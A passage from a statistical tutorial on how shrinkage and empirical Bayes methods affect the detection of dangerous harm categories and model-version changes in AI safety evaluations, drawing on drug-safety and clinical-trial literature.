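Because the categories are the same size and share one prior, shrinkage does not change their order. A raw rate of 4% becomes (4 + 6.2)/382 = 2.7%, so a threshold of 2.7% on the shrunken rates flags the same categories as 4% on the raw ones. Detection falls from 72% to 8% only because the threshold stayed at 4%. This mismatch could easily arise if a company sets a limit for raw rates and an analyst later replaces them with shrunken ones.

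The conversion from 4% to 2.7% holds only for this prior. An evaluator who fits a new prior to each run also has to recalculate the threshold each time. When the estimated between-group variance is zero, as it is in about a fifth of runs, every category gets the same estimate and no threshold can separate them.

### Categories of different sizes

Shrinkage can change the ranking of categories that differ in size. With the same prior, a category with 2 harmful responses in 15 prompts has a raw rate of 13.3% and a shrunken rate of (2 + 6.2)/(15 + 282) = 2.8%. A category with 6 in 100 has a lower raw rate, 6%, but a higher shrunken rate, 3.2%. Shrinkage similarly improved the ranking of subgroups in the simulations by Wolbers and colleagues.

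For a category with 15 prompts, the choice between raw and shrunken rates affects when the alarm triggers, even after the evaluator converts the threshold. On raw rates, a single harmful response (6.7%) exceeds the 4% threshold. A category with a true rate of 6% would trigger the alarm in 60% of runs, and one with a true rate of 2% would trigger it in 26%. On shrunken rates with a threshold of 2.7%, triggering the alarm takes two harmful responses. The false-alarm rate for the 2% category drops to about 4%, but the 6% category now triggers the alarm in only 23% of runs. Which method is better depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed detection.

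### Setting the threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability, given the data, that a category is dangerous. If the evaluator ignores the category, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If they investigate, it is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Investigating is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the effect is real. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The common rule of acting only when the probability exceeds 95% is the best choice if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, but most safety evaluators would want to give more weight to misses.

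To compute p in the running example, assume that each category has a 1 in 20 chance of having a true rate of 6% and otherwise has a rate of 2%. Bayes' theorem then gives

p = 0.05 f₆(x) / (0.05 f₆(x) + 0.95 f₂(x)),

where f₆(x) and f₂(x) are the binomial probabilities of x harmful responses in 100 prompts at the two rates. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the evaluator investigates every category with at least that many harmful responses.

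| Harmful responses in 100 | Shrunken rate | p | 6% category caught | Expected false alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% | 7% | 86% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 20% | 72% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 43% | 56% | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3.5% | 70% | 39% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 3.7% | 88% | 25% | 0.02 |
| 9 | 3.98% | 96% | 15% | 0.004 |
| 10 | 4.2% | 99% | 8% | 0.0007 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should investigate at seven harmful responses. If a miss is 20 times as bad, they should investigate at four. The expected loss per run is then equivalent to 5.5 false alarms, compared with 18.5 if they wait for a shrunken rate above 4%. The same rule also justifies more testing in a small category with one harmful response in 15 prompts, because p is 8%, even though the category's shrunken rate is only 2.4%.

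In practice, the evaluator does not know that the dangerous rate is 6% or that one category in 20 has it. They could instead use the fitted beta prior to compute the probability that a category's true rate is above 4%. For six harmful responses in 100, this probability is 18%, because rates as high as 6% are very unlikely under the beta prior. A 95% threshold would require about 17 harmful responses, which a category with a 6% rate almost never produces. A 4.8% threshold still requires four, as before. In this example, the low threshold is therefore less sensitive to the choice of prior, as well as better suited to the consequences of each kind of error.

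### Sign errors and false discoveries

Two other rules are common when there are many groups. The statistician Matthew Stephens proposed the local false sign rate, which is the probability of getting the direction of an effect wrong. If d is the true difference between a group and some reference value, the rate is

min{ P(d ≥ 0 | data), P(d ≤ 0 | data) }.

The evaluator claims that a category is better or worse than average only if the local false sign rate, the probability that the claimed direction is wrong, is small, for example below 5%. With the beta prior and the overall mean of 2.2% as the reference, a category with six harmful responses in 100 has a local false sign rate of about one in eight. The category is probably worse than average, but that rate is too high for a 5% rule. Passing the rule also doesn't mean that the difference is large, since a category with a rate of 2.3% would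 pass with enough prompts.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. A Bayesian evaluator can control it by flagging groups from the highest p down, for as long as the average of 1 − p among the flagged groups stays below a limit. In the running example, with a limit of 5%, a category flagged on its own would need nine harmful responses, and the evaluator would catch the 6% category in about 15% of runs. Controlling the false discovery rate keeps the list of flags credible, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous categories the evaluator misses.

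### A score that penalises underestimates more

Researchers can also build unequal costs into the score they use to compare estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, do this for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the score is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

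A lower score is better. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, overestimating a probability scores about the same as underestimating it by the same factor. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more. At α = 2, with a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Squared error corresponds to α = 0, where an estimate of twice the true value scores four times as high as an estimate of half the true value.

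Parulekar and Liu tested the score on transformers with one, two and four layers. They compared several estimators of the probability that a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction on a random input. One estimator was less biased, and another tended to overestimate. At α = 1.5, the less biased estimator did better on two of the models and tied on the third. At α = 2, the overestimating one did better. They suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety oversight, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. They do not claim that results from such small models carry over to modern ones.

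However, a higher α does not raise the best estimate. The derivative of B with respect to p is (p − q)(p + ε)^(−α). If q is uncertain, the average of this derivative is zero when p equals the posterior mean of q, whatever α is. The posterior mean is the shrunken estimate, so an evaluator with the right prior would report the same number under squared error and under a score that punishes underestimates severely. (When Parulekar and Liu average over events, they also add weights that depend on q, and these can shift the best estimate for some values of α.)

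The score can even favour shrinkage in the running example. In 93% of runs, at least one of the 19 categories with a true rate of 2% has a raw rate of zero. At α = 2, each zero gets a huge penalty, or an infinite one without ε. The raw rates would therefore score badly overall, although they give an unbiased estimate for the dangerous category. An evaluator who worries most about misses gets more protection from lowering the alarm threshold than from changing the score.

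### Do many comparisons need a correction?

An evaluator who tests 20 categories at the 5% level can expect about one false alarm even if all the categories are equally safe. The traditional Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model usually makes such corrections unnecessary. Corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other, so fewer differences appear statistically significant.

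The difference between two raw estimates, each with sampling variance σ², has a standard error of √2σ. Shrinkage multiplies the difference by the shrinkage weight w. If the centre and the between-group variance are known, the normal–normal model gives the difference a posterior standard deviation of √(2w)σ. Shrinkage therefore multiplies the ratio of the difference to its uncertainty by √w. With the weight of 0.26 from the running example, two raw rates must differ by 3.8 standard errors, instead of 1.96, before the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. This is slightly stricter than a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs of categories, which requires 3.65.

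The strictness depends on how much the groups differ, not directly on how many there are. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, where true differences are large, they found more clear differences with their model than with the Bonferroni method. When groups barely differ, the model yields very few.

Gelman and colleagues also simulated a study of coaching in eight schools, which allows 28 pairwise comparisons. The table shows their results when the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points (small differences) and 10 points (large differences). The raw estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18 points.

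| | Separate estimates | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| **Small differences** | | |
| Comparisons that were significant | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Of these, correct direction | 64% | 73% |
| **Large differences** | | |
| Comparisons that were significant | 12% | 4% |
| Of these, correct direction | 88% | 96% |

When differences were large, these percentages correspond to about 3.0 correct and 0.4 wrong findings per simulated study for the separate estimates, and 1.1 correct and 0.04 wrong for the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model therefore lost about five correct findings for each wrong one it avoided. That is acceptable for a researcher whose published mistakes do serious harm, but not for an evaluator who can check a suspicious category with another few hundred prompts.

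Gelman and colleagues also assume that true effects are almost never exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about errors of sign or size. That assumption is reasonable for harmful-response rates, since two categories rarely have identical true rates. But their 95% rule treats errors in both directions the same, and calling a model safer than its predecessor when it is more dangerous is usually much worse than the opposite mistake.

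Another premise is exchangeability, which may not hold. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on how magnetic fields at 38 frequencies affect chick brains, and they say their normal model would be inappropriate if the fields had an effect at some frequencies and none at others. They also say that a hierarchical model might not be the best choice for outcomes from very different domains. The outcomes in a table that ranges from copyright to chemical weapons arguably fit that description.

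If the premises fail, a Bonferroni correction is still a poor alternative for safety. Berry (2012), in *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"*, objects that the more side effects researchers examine, the harder the correction makes it to identify a drug as unsafe. The same happens with harm categories, although testing more of them doesn't make any one less dangerous. Suppose the evaluator tests whether a category's rate exceeds a known baseline of 2%, using 100 prompts and a one-sided 5% level. With one category, the test needs at least six harmful responses to flag it and detects a true rate of 6% in 56% of runs. With 20 categories and a Bonferroni correction, it needs at least eight and detects that rate in 25% of runs. With 200 categories, it needs at least nine and detects it in 15%.

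### Shrinkage in drug-safety databases

For decades, drug regulators have used shrinkage in deciding when to raise an alarm. After a drug reaches the market, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to databases such as the one run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Analysts look for drug and side-effect pairs that appear in more reports than expected. In *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025) analyse reports on six cholesterol-lowering drugs from a database extract of almost 64 million reports.

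For side effect i and drug j, let N be the number of reports and E the number expected if the two were unrelated. Analysts usually estimate E by multiplying the total for the side effect by the total for the drug and dividing by the total for the whole database. The model is

N ~ Poisson(Eλ),

where λ is the ratio of the true reporting rate to the expected one. In the simplest version, λ has a gamma prior with mean 1, whose two parameters both equal α (unrelated to the α in the score above). The posterior mean is then (N + α)/(E + α). With α = 0.5, a value that earlier researchers recommended, one report where 0.01 were expected gives a raw ratio of 100 and a shrunken ratio of 2.9. Three reports where 0.1 were expected give 30 and 5.8. When there are 300 reports and 100 expected, the ratio stays at about 3.

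A common rule flags a pair if the posterior probability that λ is above 1 exceeds 95%. In these examples, the rule flags the three reports, which give a probability of 99%, but not the single report, which gives about 80%. Shrinkage suppresses alarms from isolated reports without requiring hundreds of reports to flag a rare side effect. The rule can flag a well-documented ratio of 1.2, so analysts also need to look at the estimated size.

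In 1999 William DuMouchel replaced the single gamma prior with a mixture of two, one for the many unrelated pairs and the other for the few real signals. If a pair has far more reports than expected, the model gives more weight to the signal component and shrinks the pair's ratio less. Tan and colleagues allow the prior to have many components. In their simulations, the more flexible methods detected signals at least as well as existing ones, judged by false discovery rate and sensitivity (the share of real signals caught), and improved the estimates of signal strength by more. A better prior can therefore substantially improve the estimates while having much less effect on which pairs are flagged.

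An evaluator could apply the same statistical model to a table of harmful responses by AI model and category, but would need to choose the expected counts carefully. If they are based on each AI model's total, the method can find unusual combinations of model and category but cannot detect an effect shared by all categories. An AI model that gave three times as many harmful responses as its rivals in every category would also have expected counts three times as high, so every λ would be close to 1 and the analysis would flag nothing. Reporting databases also lack a proper control group, so analysts treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the drug caused the harm.

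### When related side effects share information

Clinical trials have control groups but are often too small to reveal rare side effects. In *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, DuMouchel (2012) pools information across related side effects instead of across drugs. His example combines eight studies with 5,752 patients and covers ten problems linked to dehydration or kidney function. The model shrinks the drug's estimated effect on each problem, measured as a log odds ratio, toward an average over the ten problems.

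DuMouchel does not shrink that average toward zero, because he wants the method to stay sensitive to harm, but he shrinks differences between patient subgroups toward zero because he considers large ones less likely and more prone to false alarms.

Shrinkage can strengthen a safety warning, as it did for anuria, in which the kidneys stop producing urine. Anuria occurred in eight patients on the drug and in none of the others. In a comparison regression with very little shrinkage, the estimate was too uncertain for the effect to be statistically significant. The full model lowered the estimated odds ratio but also narrowed its interval, and the lower limit rose above 1. It moved the estimate toward the typical odds ratio for the ten problems, 4.4, which itself indicated harm. In the running example, shrinkage weakens the warning because it moves the estimate toward 2.2%, a safe value.

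The same mechanism can hide a serious problem. In another comment, McEvoy and Tiwari (2012), two FDA statisticians, imagine analysing a severe but rare side effect together with milder, more frequent ones. The estimate for the rare effect then depends heavily on the data for the frequent ones, which pull it toward no effect if the drug does not cause the milder problems. McEvoy and Tiwari conclude that an analysis that shares information is not inherently better than one that does not. Berry describes the same dependence more favourably. If a drug seems to increase both nausea and vomiting, each finding supports the other, and if only nausea rises, the evidence for it becomes less convincing.

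DuMouchel agrees in *Rejoinder* (2012), his reply to these comments, that the risk is real. He says that researchers should judge whether side effects are exchangeable before they look at the data. If they choose only those with high odds ratios, the effects will look more alike than they are, and the model will shrink the estimates too much. But Evans notes in *An Answer to Multiple Problems with Analysis of Data on Harms?* (2012) that the standard medical dictionary has more than 16,000 terms for side effects, and that deciding which to include will not always be easy.

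DuMouchel's simulations support part of the argument about multiple comparisons. In each of 2,000 simulated datasets, he picked the most significant of 80 or 160 subgroup effects. The true values of the selected effects averaged 0.976 on the logarithmic scale, and the shrunken estimates were only 0.004 too high on average, so this selection caused almost no bias. But he generated the data from the same kind of model he fitted. In the running example, where one category differs and the rest are equal, the shrunken estimate for the category with the highest rate is too low on average.

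Some intervals were too narrow even when the data matched the model. For subgroup effects averaged over the side effects, the 90% intervals missed the true value about 30% of the time, a result DuMouchel calls puzzling. McEvoy and Tiwari checked the software and found that its standard errors were smaller than those from a full Bayesian calculation and that its false-positive rate was slightly above the intended 10%. DuMouchel recommends running the regression with very little shrinkage alongside the full model, so analysts can see which alarms depend on information from other side effects.

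## What the estimates are pulled toward, and how hard

Before shrinking any estimates, an evaluator has to decide which groups share a centre and how far from it a group's true value could plausibly be. Giving groups a common centre assumes they are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the evaluator has no reason to expect any particular group to be higher or lower than the others. Twenty harm categories can be exchangeable in this sense even if their true rates are very different.

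An evaluator can check the assumption by imagining that the category names were shuffled before the test. If the evaluator would still accept the same analysis, the categories are exchangeable. Wolbers and colleagues describe a similar condition for clinical subgroups: the labels must carry no information about which subgroups respond unusually to a drug. They find this reasonable for the levels of one characteristic, such as regions, but consider it a much stronger assumption when one analysis covers characteristics as different as sex and region. Analyzing copyright and chemical weapons together in one test set requires the stronger assumption.

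### A category flagged in advance

Suppose testers report before the evaluation that a model seems willing to help with chemical weapons. The evaluator now expects a high estimate for that category, so the category is no longer exchangeable with the others. The simplest remedy is to leave the chemical weapons estimate unshrunken and pool the rest.

If the flagged category is the 6% one in the running example, leaving it unshrunken lowers its expected squared error from 8.29 to 5.64 squared points. Complete pooling then gives each of the other 19 an error of about 0.10, compared with 0.15 before, because they no longer share a centre with an unusual category. If the warning was wrong and the evaluator left out an ordinary category instead, the average error over all 20 would rise only from 0.56 to 0.65.

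Evaluators have to flag any exemption from shrinkage before they see the data, because the highest raw rate usually overestimates the true rate. In drug trials, Wolbers and colleagues allow exemptions based on prior knowledge, such as for subgroups defined by a biomarker directly linked to the drug's target.

If there are several flagged categories, they can have their own centre. Suppose four categories have a true rate of 5% and sixteen have 2%. With one centre for all 20, a raw rate of 6% in a flagged category becomes 3.8%. With separate centres it becomes 5%, the true rate. Four categories are too few to estimate how much the flagged rates differ, so the evaluator may have to assume the same between-group variance for both sets.

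### A model trained differently

Language models in a comparison are rarely exchangeable either. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 adversarial prompts to eight models, two successive releases from each of four developers. Mistral's Pixtral models were the most vulnerable in both generations. Anthropic's Claude models were the least vulnerable, largely because they refused most often. Part of this result was predictable from the developer alone, and shrinking all eight models toward one centre would have made Pixtral look safer and Claude more dangerous.

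The evaluator can put such knowledge into the prior as a predictor. Gelman and Vákár (2021), in *Slamming the sham*, a paper on repeated experiments, suggest replacing the common centre with a regression whenever the groups differ in a known way:

θ_j ~ Normal(a + b x_j, τ²)

x_j could record the training method or size of model j. The estimator pulls each model's raw rate toward the rate predicted from x_j, and τ² measures only the variation between models that x_j doesn't explain.

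A predictor helps only if several groups share it. If just one model in the table had its safety training removed, only that model provides data on b. With a flat prior on b, the prediction for that model equals its raw rate, so its estimate is not shrunk.

### A rate that rises over releases

Order can also break exchangeability. Suppose five successive releases give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 harmful responses in 200 prompts each, so the raw rate climbs from 1% to 3%. The variance of the raw rates is 0.63 squared percentage points, and the sampling variance at the average rate of 2% is 0.98. The moment estimate of τ² is therefore zero, and every release gets an estimate of 2%. The estimates would be the same if the five rates had come in any other order.

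With the release number as a predictor, the fitted line rises by 0.5 points per release, with a standard error of 0.31. The estimate for the latest release is 3%, with a standard error of 0.77 points, compared with 0.99 for the raw rate. The evaluator can now see a possible rise, but the evidence for it is weak because the slope is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

A straight line also predicts 3.5% for the next release, which may be wrong if the rise has stopped. Gelman and Vákár mention a Gaussian process as a more flexible option. It pulls neighbouring points toward similar values without fixing the shape of the curve, but it needs more than a handful of releases to be useful. One trend also may not fit all developers. In the experiment by Ford and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, but less often against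 the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Two releases per developer are too few to distinguish a trend from a single jump.

### A new version after a quiet history

The most tempting use of pooling across model versions is to make the estimate for a new version less noisy. Suppose earlier versions of a model had harmful-response rates around 1%, with a between-version standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The new version gives 6 harmful responses to 200 prompts, or 3%.

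The between-version variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the sampling variance at a rate of 1% is 1 × 99/200 = 0.495. The weight on the new version's own data is 0.09/0.585 = 0.15, so the reported rate is 0.15 × 3% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.3%.

Yet a version like the earlier ones would give six or more harmful responses in only about one run in 40. The Wilson interval from the new version's prompts alone is 1.4% to 6.4%, which excludes the reported rate. The beta–binomial formula also gives an estimate of 1.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.0%. If the true rate is 3%, intervals computed this way would almost never contain it.

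The next table shows how strongly the result depends on the history. Its last column gives the number of prompts on the new version that would carry the same weight as the history.

| Between-version standard deviation | Weight on own data | A raw 3% becomes | History is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.02 | 1.0% | 9,900 prompts |
| 0.3 points | 0.15 | 1.3% | 1,100 prompts |
| 0.5 points | 0.34 | 1.7% | 400 prompts |
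| 1.0 point | 0.67 | 2.3% | 100 prompts |

A steady rate across past versions makes a change in the next one harder to detect, because τ² measures how much past updates moved the rate. If those updates were minor, a small τ² is right for another minor update. It doesn't indicate how far a new training method might move the rate, but the formula uses the same τ² in both cases. The steadier the earlier versions were, the more the formula shrinks the difference between them and the first version that departs from them.

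The evaluator may also underestimate how much earlier versions varied. With ten earlier versions tested on 200 prompts each, the moment estimate of τ² would be zero about 40% of the time, even though the true standard deviation is 0.3 points. The evaluator would then report 1.0% for the new version.

A safer method is to pool only the earlier versions, which gives a precise baseline of 1%, and to estimate the change from that baseline separately, without shrinkage. The evaluator then reports a rise of 2 percentage points with a wide interval. If the evaluator decided before the test, for good reason, to treat the update as routine, the report can also include the shrunken rate.

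### Fixed and random effects

Many evaluators fit mixed models, which are regressions that shrink the terms the evaluator chooses to treat as random effects and leave the fixed effects unshrunk. A random effect is assumed to come from a distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the data, so its estimate shrinks toward zero, which means toward whatever the rest of the regression predicts.

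Ford and colleagues collected 82,256 human ratings of harm on a five-point scale. In outline, for model m, input type s, prompt j and annotator k, their regression is

g(P(rating ≤ c)) = κ_c − (β_m + γ_s + a_j + b_k),

where g converts a probability to an unbounded scale and κ_c is the threshold between ratings c and c + 1. The model effects β_m are fixed and the prompt and annotator effects, a_j and b_k, are random.

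Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, made the opposite choice for models. They analysed 29,923 attempts at agent tasks by 54 language models running in 13 scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. For task i, model m and scaffold a in one benchmark, their regression is

logit(p_ima) = β + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_im + u_ia + u_ma,

and every u is a random effect with its own variance.

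| Term | Ford and colleagues | Hardy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model's overall level | Fixed, no shrinkage | Random, shrinks toward the average model |
| Difficulty of a prompt or task | Random, shrinks | Random, shrinks |
| Strictness of an annotator | Random, shrinks | Not applicable |
| A model's unusual result on one prompt or task | No term | Random, shrinks |
| A model's unusual result in one scaffold | Not applicable | Random, shrinks |

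The model effects are fixed, so the regression does not shrink the estimated change for a release that became more harmful. But leaving out a term is equivalent to setting its variance to zero, which shrinks its effects to zero. Without a term for combinations of model and prompt, a model that fails only on a few disinformation prompts looks slightly worse overall, and the regression cannot show which prompts it fails on.

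Random annotator effects can also distort the comparison between older and newer models. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. If the second panel was stricter on average, most of that difference would be included in the regression's estimates for the newer models. A stricter panel alone could not explain why attack success rose for two families and fell for the other two, but it could change the size of every shift.

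Hardy and colleagues ask how reliably leaderboards rank models. Random model effects suit this question because answering it requires the variance of each term more than the estimate for any one model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models in general.

The same regression is less suited to finding an isolated effect, such as a model that misbehaves in one scaffold. Most of the benchmarks have only two scaffolds and none has more than three, so the data provide little information about how much such effects vary, and the prior has a large influence. Hardy and colleagues warn that hierarchical priors can produce estimates for comparisons that the data barely support. They also cannot separate a failure specific to one task, model and scaffold from chance, because few combinations were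 tried more than once. They measured task success, but a safety leaderboard with the same structure would have the same problem.

As with HiBayES, an evaluator can shrink the terms that only add noise, such as prompt difficulty and annotator strictness, without shrinking the difference between models.

### The shape of the prior

A normal prior gives every group of the same size the same weight, however far its raw estimate lies from the centre. Other shapes let the weight rise with distance:

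- A Student-t prior looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, so it treats large deviations as less surprising.
- A spike-and-slab prior gives each group some probability of lying exactly at the centre (the spike) and otherwise draws its deviation from a broad distribution (the slab).
- A mixture of two normals replaces the spike with a narrow distribution. DuMouchel's two-component prior for drug-safety reports works similarly.
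- A horseshoe prior gives each group its own scale, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and multiplies it by a small scale common to all groups. It behaves like a smooth version of the spike and slab.

Wolbers and colleagues point out that under a horseshoe prior, the exchangeability assumption mainly represents uncertainty about which effects are real, and no longer implies that the real ones are similar in size.

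The table compares the prior shapes for groups whose raw estimates lie one, three and five standard errors above the centre. In the running example, these are raw rates of about 3.7%, 6.6% and 9.5%. The first four priors have the same variance, chosen to give the normal prior the weight of 0.26 used earlier. The spike and the narrow normal each have a probability of 95%. The horseshoe has no finite variance, so its common scale follows a rule of thumb for one unusual group in 20.

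| Prior | Raw deviation of 1 | Raw deviation of 3 | Raw deviation of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.26 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.21 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Mixture of two normals | 0.11 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Spike-and-slab | 0.02 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Horseshoe | 0.04 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

Heavy-tailed priors shrink large deviations less than the normal prior does. At five standard errors, the normal prior keeps about a quarter of the deviation and the horseshoe keeps 90%. But at three standard errors every prior still removes more than half, and at one standard error all the alternatives shrink the deviation more than the normal prior does. Under these alternatives, most small deviations are likely to be noise, so a small true effect is even harder to see than under the normal prior.

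This probably explains an earlier result from the clinical simulation by Wolbers and colleagues, in which the versions with a horseshoe prior had the worst coverage for the subgroup that did not benefit. That subgroup was about two standard errors from the typical effect, which is too close for the prior's heavy tails to prevent its estimate from being pulled toward that effect.

The prior's scale matters as much as its shape. With a planned treatment effect of 0.3, one of the normal priors that Wolbers and colleagues discuss implies a median deviation of 0.11 and a 95th percentile of 0.65. Their tightest horseshoe prior has nearly the same 95th percentile, 0.68, but a median of only 0.02. The two priors look almost identical to someone who checks only whether they allow large effects.

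### A mixture for the new version

An evaluator can also use a mixture of priors to represent doubt about whether a new version resembles its predecessors. Suppose the evaluator gives 90% probability to the history-based prior from the version example and 10% to a vague prior with a mean of 5% and the weight of only 20 prompts. The data then update both the estimated rate and the probability that the new version is different.

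| Harmful responses in 200 | Raw rate | History only | Mixture | Probability of the vague prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 6 | 3% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 26% |
| 12 | 6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | over 99% |

The mixture removes almost all the shrinkage for a rise to 6% but barely reduces it for a rise to 3%. For the smaller rise, the last column is more useful than the estimate, because a 26% chance that the new version has departed from the historical pattern is a good reason to run more prompts.

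Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested a similar safeguard against a badly chosen centre. They asked language models to suggest prior centres for the coefficients of small regressions. In one test the true coefficients were random, so the suggestions were wrong by design. With 20 training examples, using the suggested centres and scales raised the prediction loss by 0.095 above that of a weak prior centred on zero. Using the data to set the scale reduced this increase to 0.023, and mixing the suggested prior with the weak one reduced it to 0.010. The average of 20 answers from the model was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

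### Lower error with worse coverage

The same audit shows that a tighter prior can improve predictions while making the estimates of individual effects less trustworthy. Zou and Liu repeatedly drew 20 training rows from larger datasets and compared the fitted coefficients with those from the full data. The table shows their results for California house prices, and its last column gives the share of coefficients that lay inside their 90% intervals. A smaller prior variance means a stronger pull toward zero.

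| Prior | Prediction error | Coefficient error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 2.26 | 1.10 | 89% |
| Variance 1 (weak) | 2.19 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Variance 0.25 | 2.15 | 0.85 | 79% |
| Variance 0.1 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 59% |
| Empirical Bayes, one variance | 2.07 | 0.98 | 59% |
| Empirical Bayes, one variance per coefficient | 1.73 | 1.07 | 31% |

The prior with the lowest prediction error had by far the worst coverage. Its lower error came from a few extreme test points. On test points within the range of the training data, all six priors had errors between 0.71 and 0.73, so there it predicted at most slightly better than the others.

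Empirical Bayes with one variance predicted better than the weak prior on three of the four datasets with continuous outcomes, but estimated the coefficients better on only two. Its 90% intervals covered 59% to 83% of the coefficients, compared with 90% to 94% for the weak prior. With a separate variance for each coefficient, coverage was 25% to 38%. A likely cause of the low coverage is the false precision, described earlier, that comes with a variance estimate close to zero.

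Coverage of new observations was much better, averaging between 83% and 89% for every method. A new observation contains its own noise, which widens the interval and hides errors in the coefficients. In a safety evaluation, the effect of one harm category corresponds to a coefficient, so good predictions of the overall rate do not show that the category estimates are sound.

The result comes from a few datasets and from regressions with eight or ten coefficients, not tables of harm rates. Its direction still follows from the mathematics, because a stronger pull both narrows the intervals and increases the bias.

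### Intervals that hold on average

The usual empirical Bayes interval has a half-width of 1.96√w σ. It has 95% coverage if the true values follow a normal distribution and the evaluator knows its variance. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that coverage can be as low as 74% with other distributions, even when the evaluator knows the variance.

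The worst case is nearly complete shrinkage, where every estimate is close to the centre and its interval extends about 1.96τ on either side. Suppose 26% of the groups lie just beyond that distance and the rest lie at the centre. The variance is 0.26 × 1.96² τ² ≈ τ², as the model assumes, but the intervals miss all the distant groups. Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that coverage falls short by less than five percentage points if the weight on a group's own data is at least 0.3. The weights in the running example (0.26) and the version example (0.15) are both lower.

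Their robust interval keeps the shrunken estimate but widens the range around it. For a group at distance d from the centre, the shrunken estimate has a standard deviation of wσ and a bias that, measured in those units, has size

b = (1 − w)d / (wσ).

The average of b² over all groups is σ²/τ². An interval with half-width χwσ misses the true value with probability Φ(b − χ) + Φ(−b − χ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Armstrong and colleagues find the distribution of b that produces the most misses for the given average of b², and choose χ so that the miss rate under that distribution is 5%. Their recommended version also estimates how heavy the tails of b's distribution are, which usually allows a smaller χ.

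In the running example, σ²/τ² is 2.8, and χ is about 5.9 when only the variance is used. The table compares the resulting intervals with the usual ones and with Wilson intervals from each category's own data. It treats the centre and the variances as known.

| 95% interval | Half-width | Coverage, 2% categories | Coverage, 6% category | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual empirical Bayes | 1.5 points | 99.9% | 2% | 95% |
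| Robust empirical Bayes | 2.3 points | nearly 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Wilson, own data only | 3.2 to 4.8 points | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both empirical Bayes intervals reach their target on average, and both nearly always miss the dangerous category.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off explicitly. Their intervals fail for groups far from the centre predicted for them, which are roughly the groups whose estimates shrinkage makes worse. Nobody can directly observe which groups these are. Adding a predictor helps somewhat, because coverage then holds on average among groups with the same predictor value, but a category unlike all the others still has no guarantee of coverage.

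The guarantee also relies on many groups. Armstrong and colleagues simulated 100 to 500 groups, and with normal errors the average coverage of the robust intervals never fell below about 92%. With skewed errors and ten observations per group, it fell to 88%. An evaluation with twenty harm categories and a few harmful responses in each has fewer groups and strongly skewed errors, so average coverage could be lower still.

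An evaluator who needs a reliable interval for one category should therefore compute it from that category's own data. Armstrong and colleagues cite a classical result showing that if a 95% interval must hold for every group separately, no method can make it more than about 15% shorter, on average, than the ordinary unshrunken interval.

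## Checks on the data already collected

An evaluator who cannot run more prompts can still apply six checks to the existing results to look for signs that shrinkage has hidden a real effect. When there are few harmful responses, however, several of these checks will show nothing even if one category is dangerous.

### Raw and shrunken estimates side by side

The simplest check is a table that lists each group's raw estimate, its shrunken estimate, the weight on its own data and an interval computed from those data alone. *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* (Bindoff, 2026) uses the pooling factor, which is one minus that weight. It is the share of an estimate's precision (one divided by the variance) that comes from the prior.

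The table applies the running example's beta prior (mean 2.2%, weight equal to 282 prompts) to categories of different sizes.

| Harmful responses | Raw rate | Weight on own data | Shrunken rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 in 400 | 6% | 0.59 | 4.4% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| 6 in 100 | 6% | 0.26 | 3.2% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
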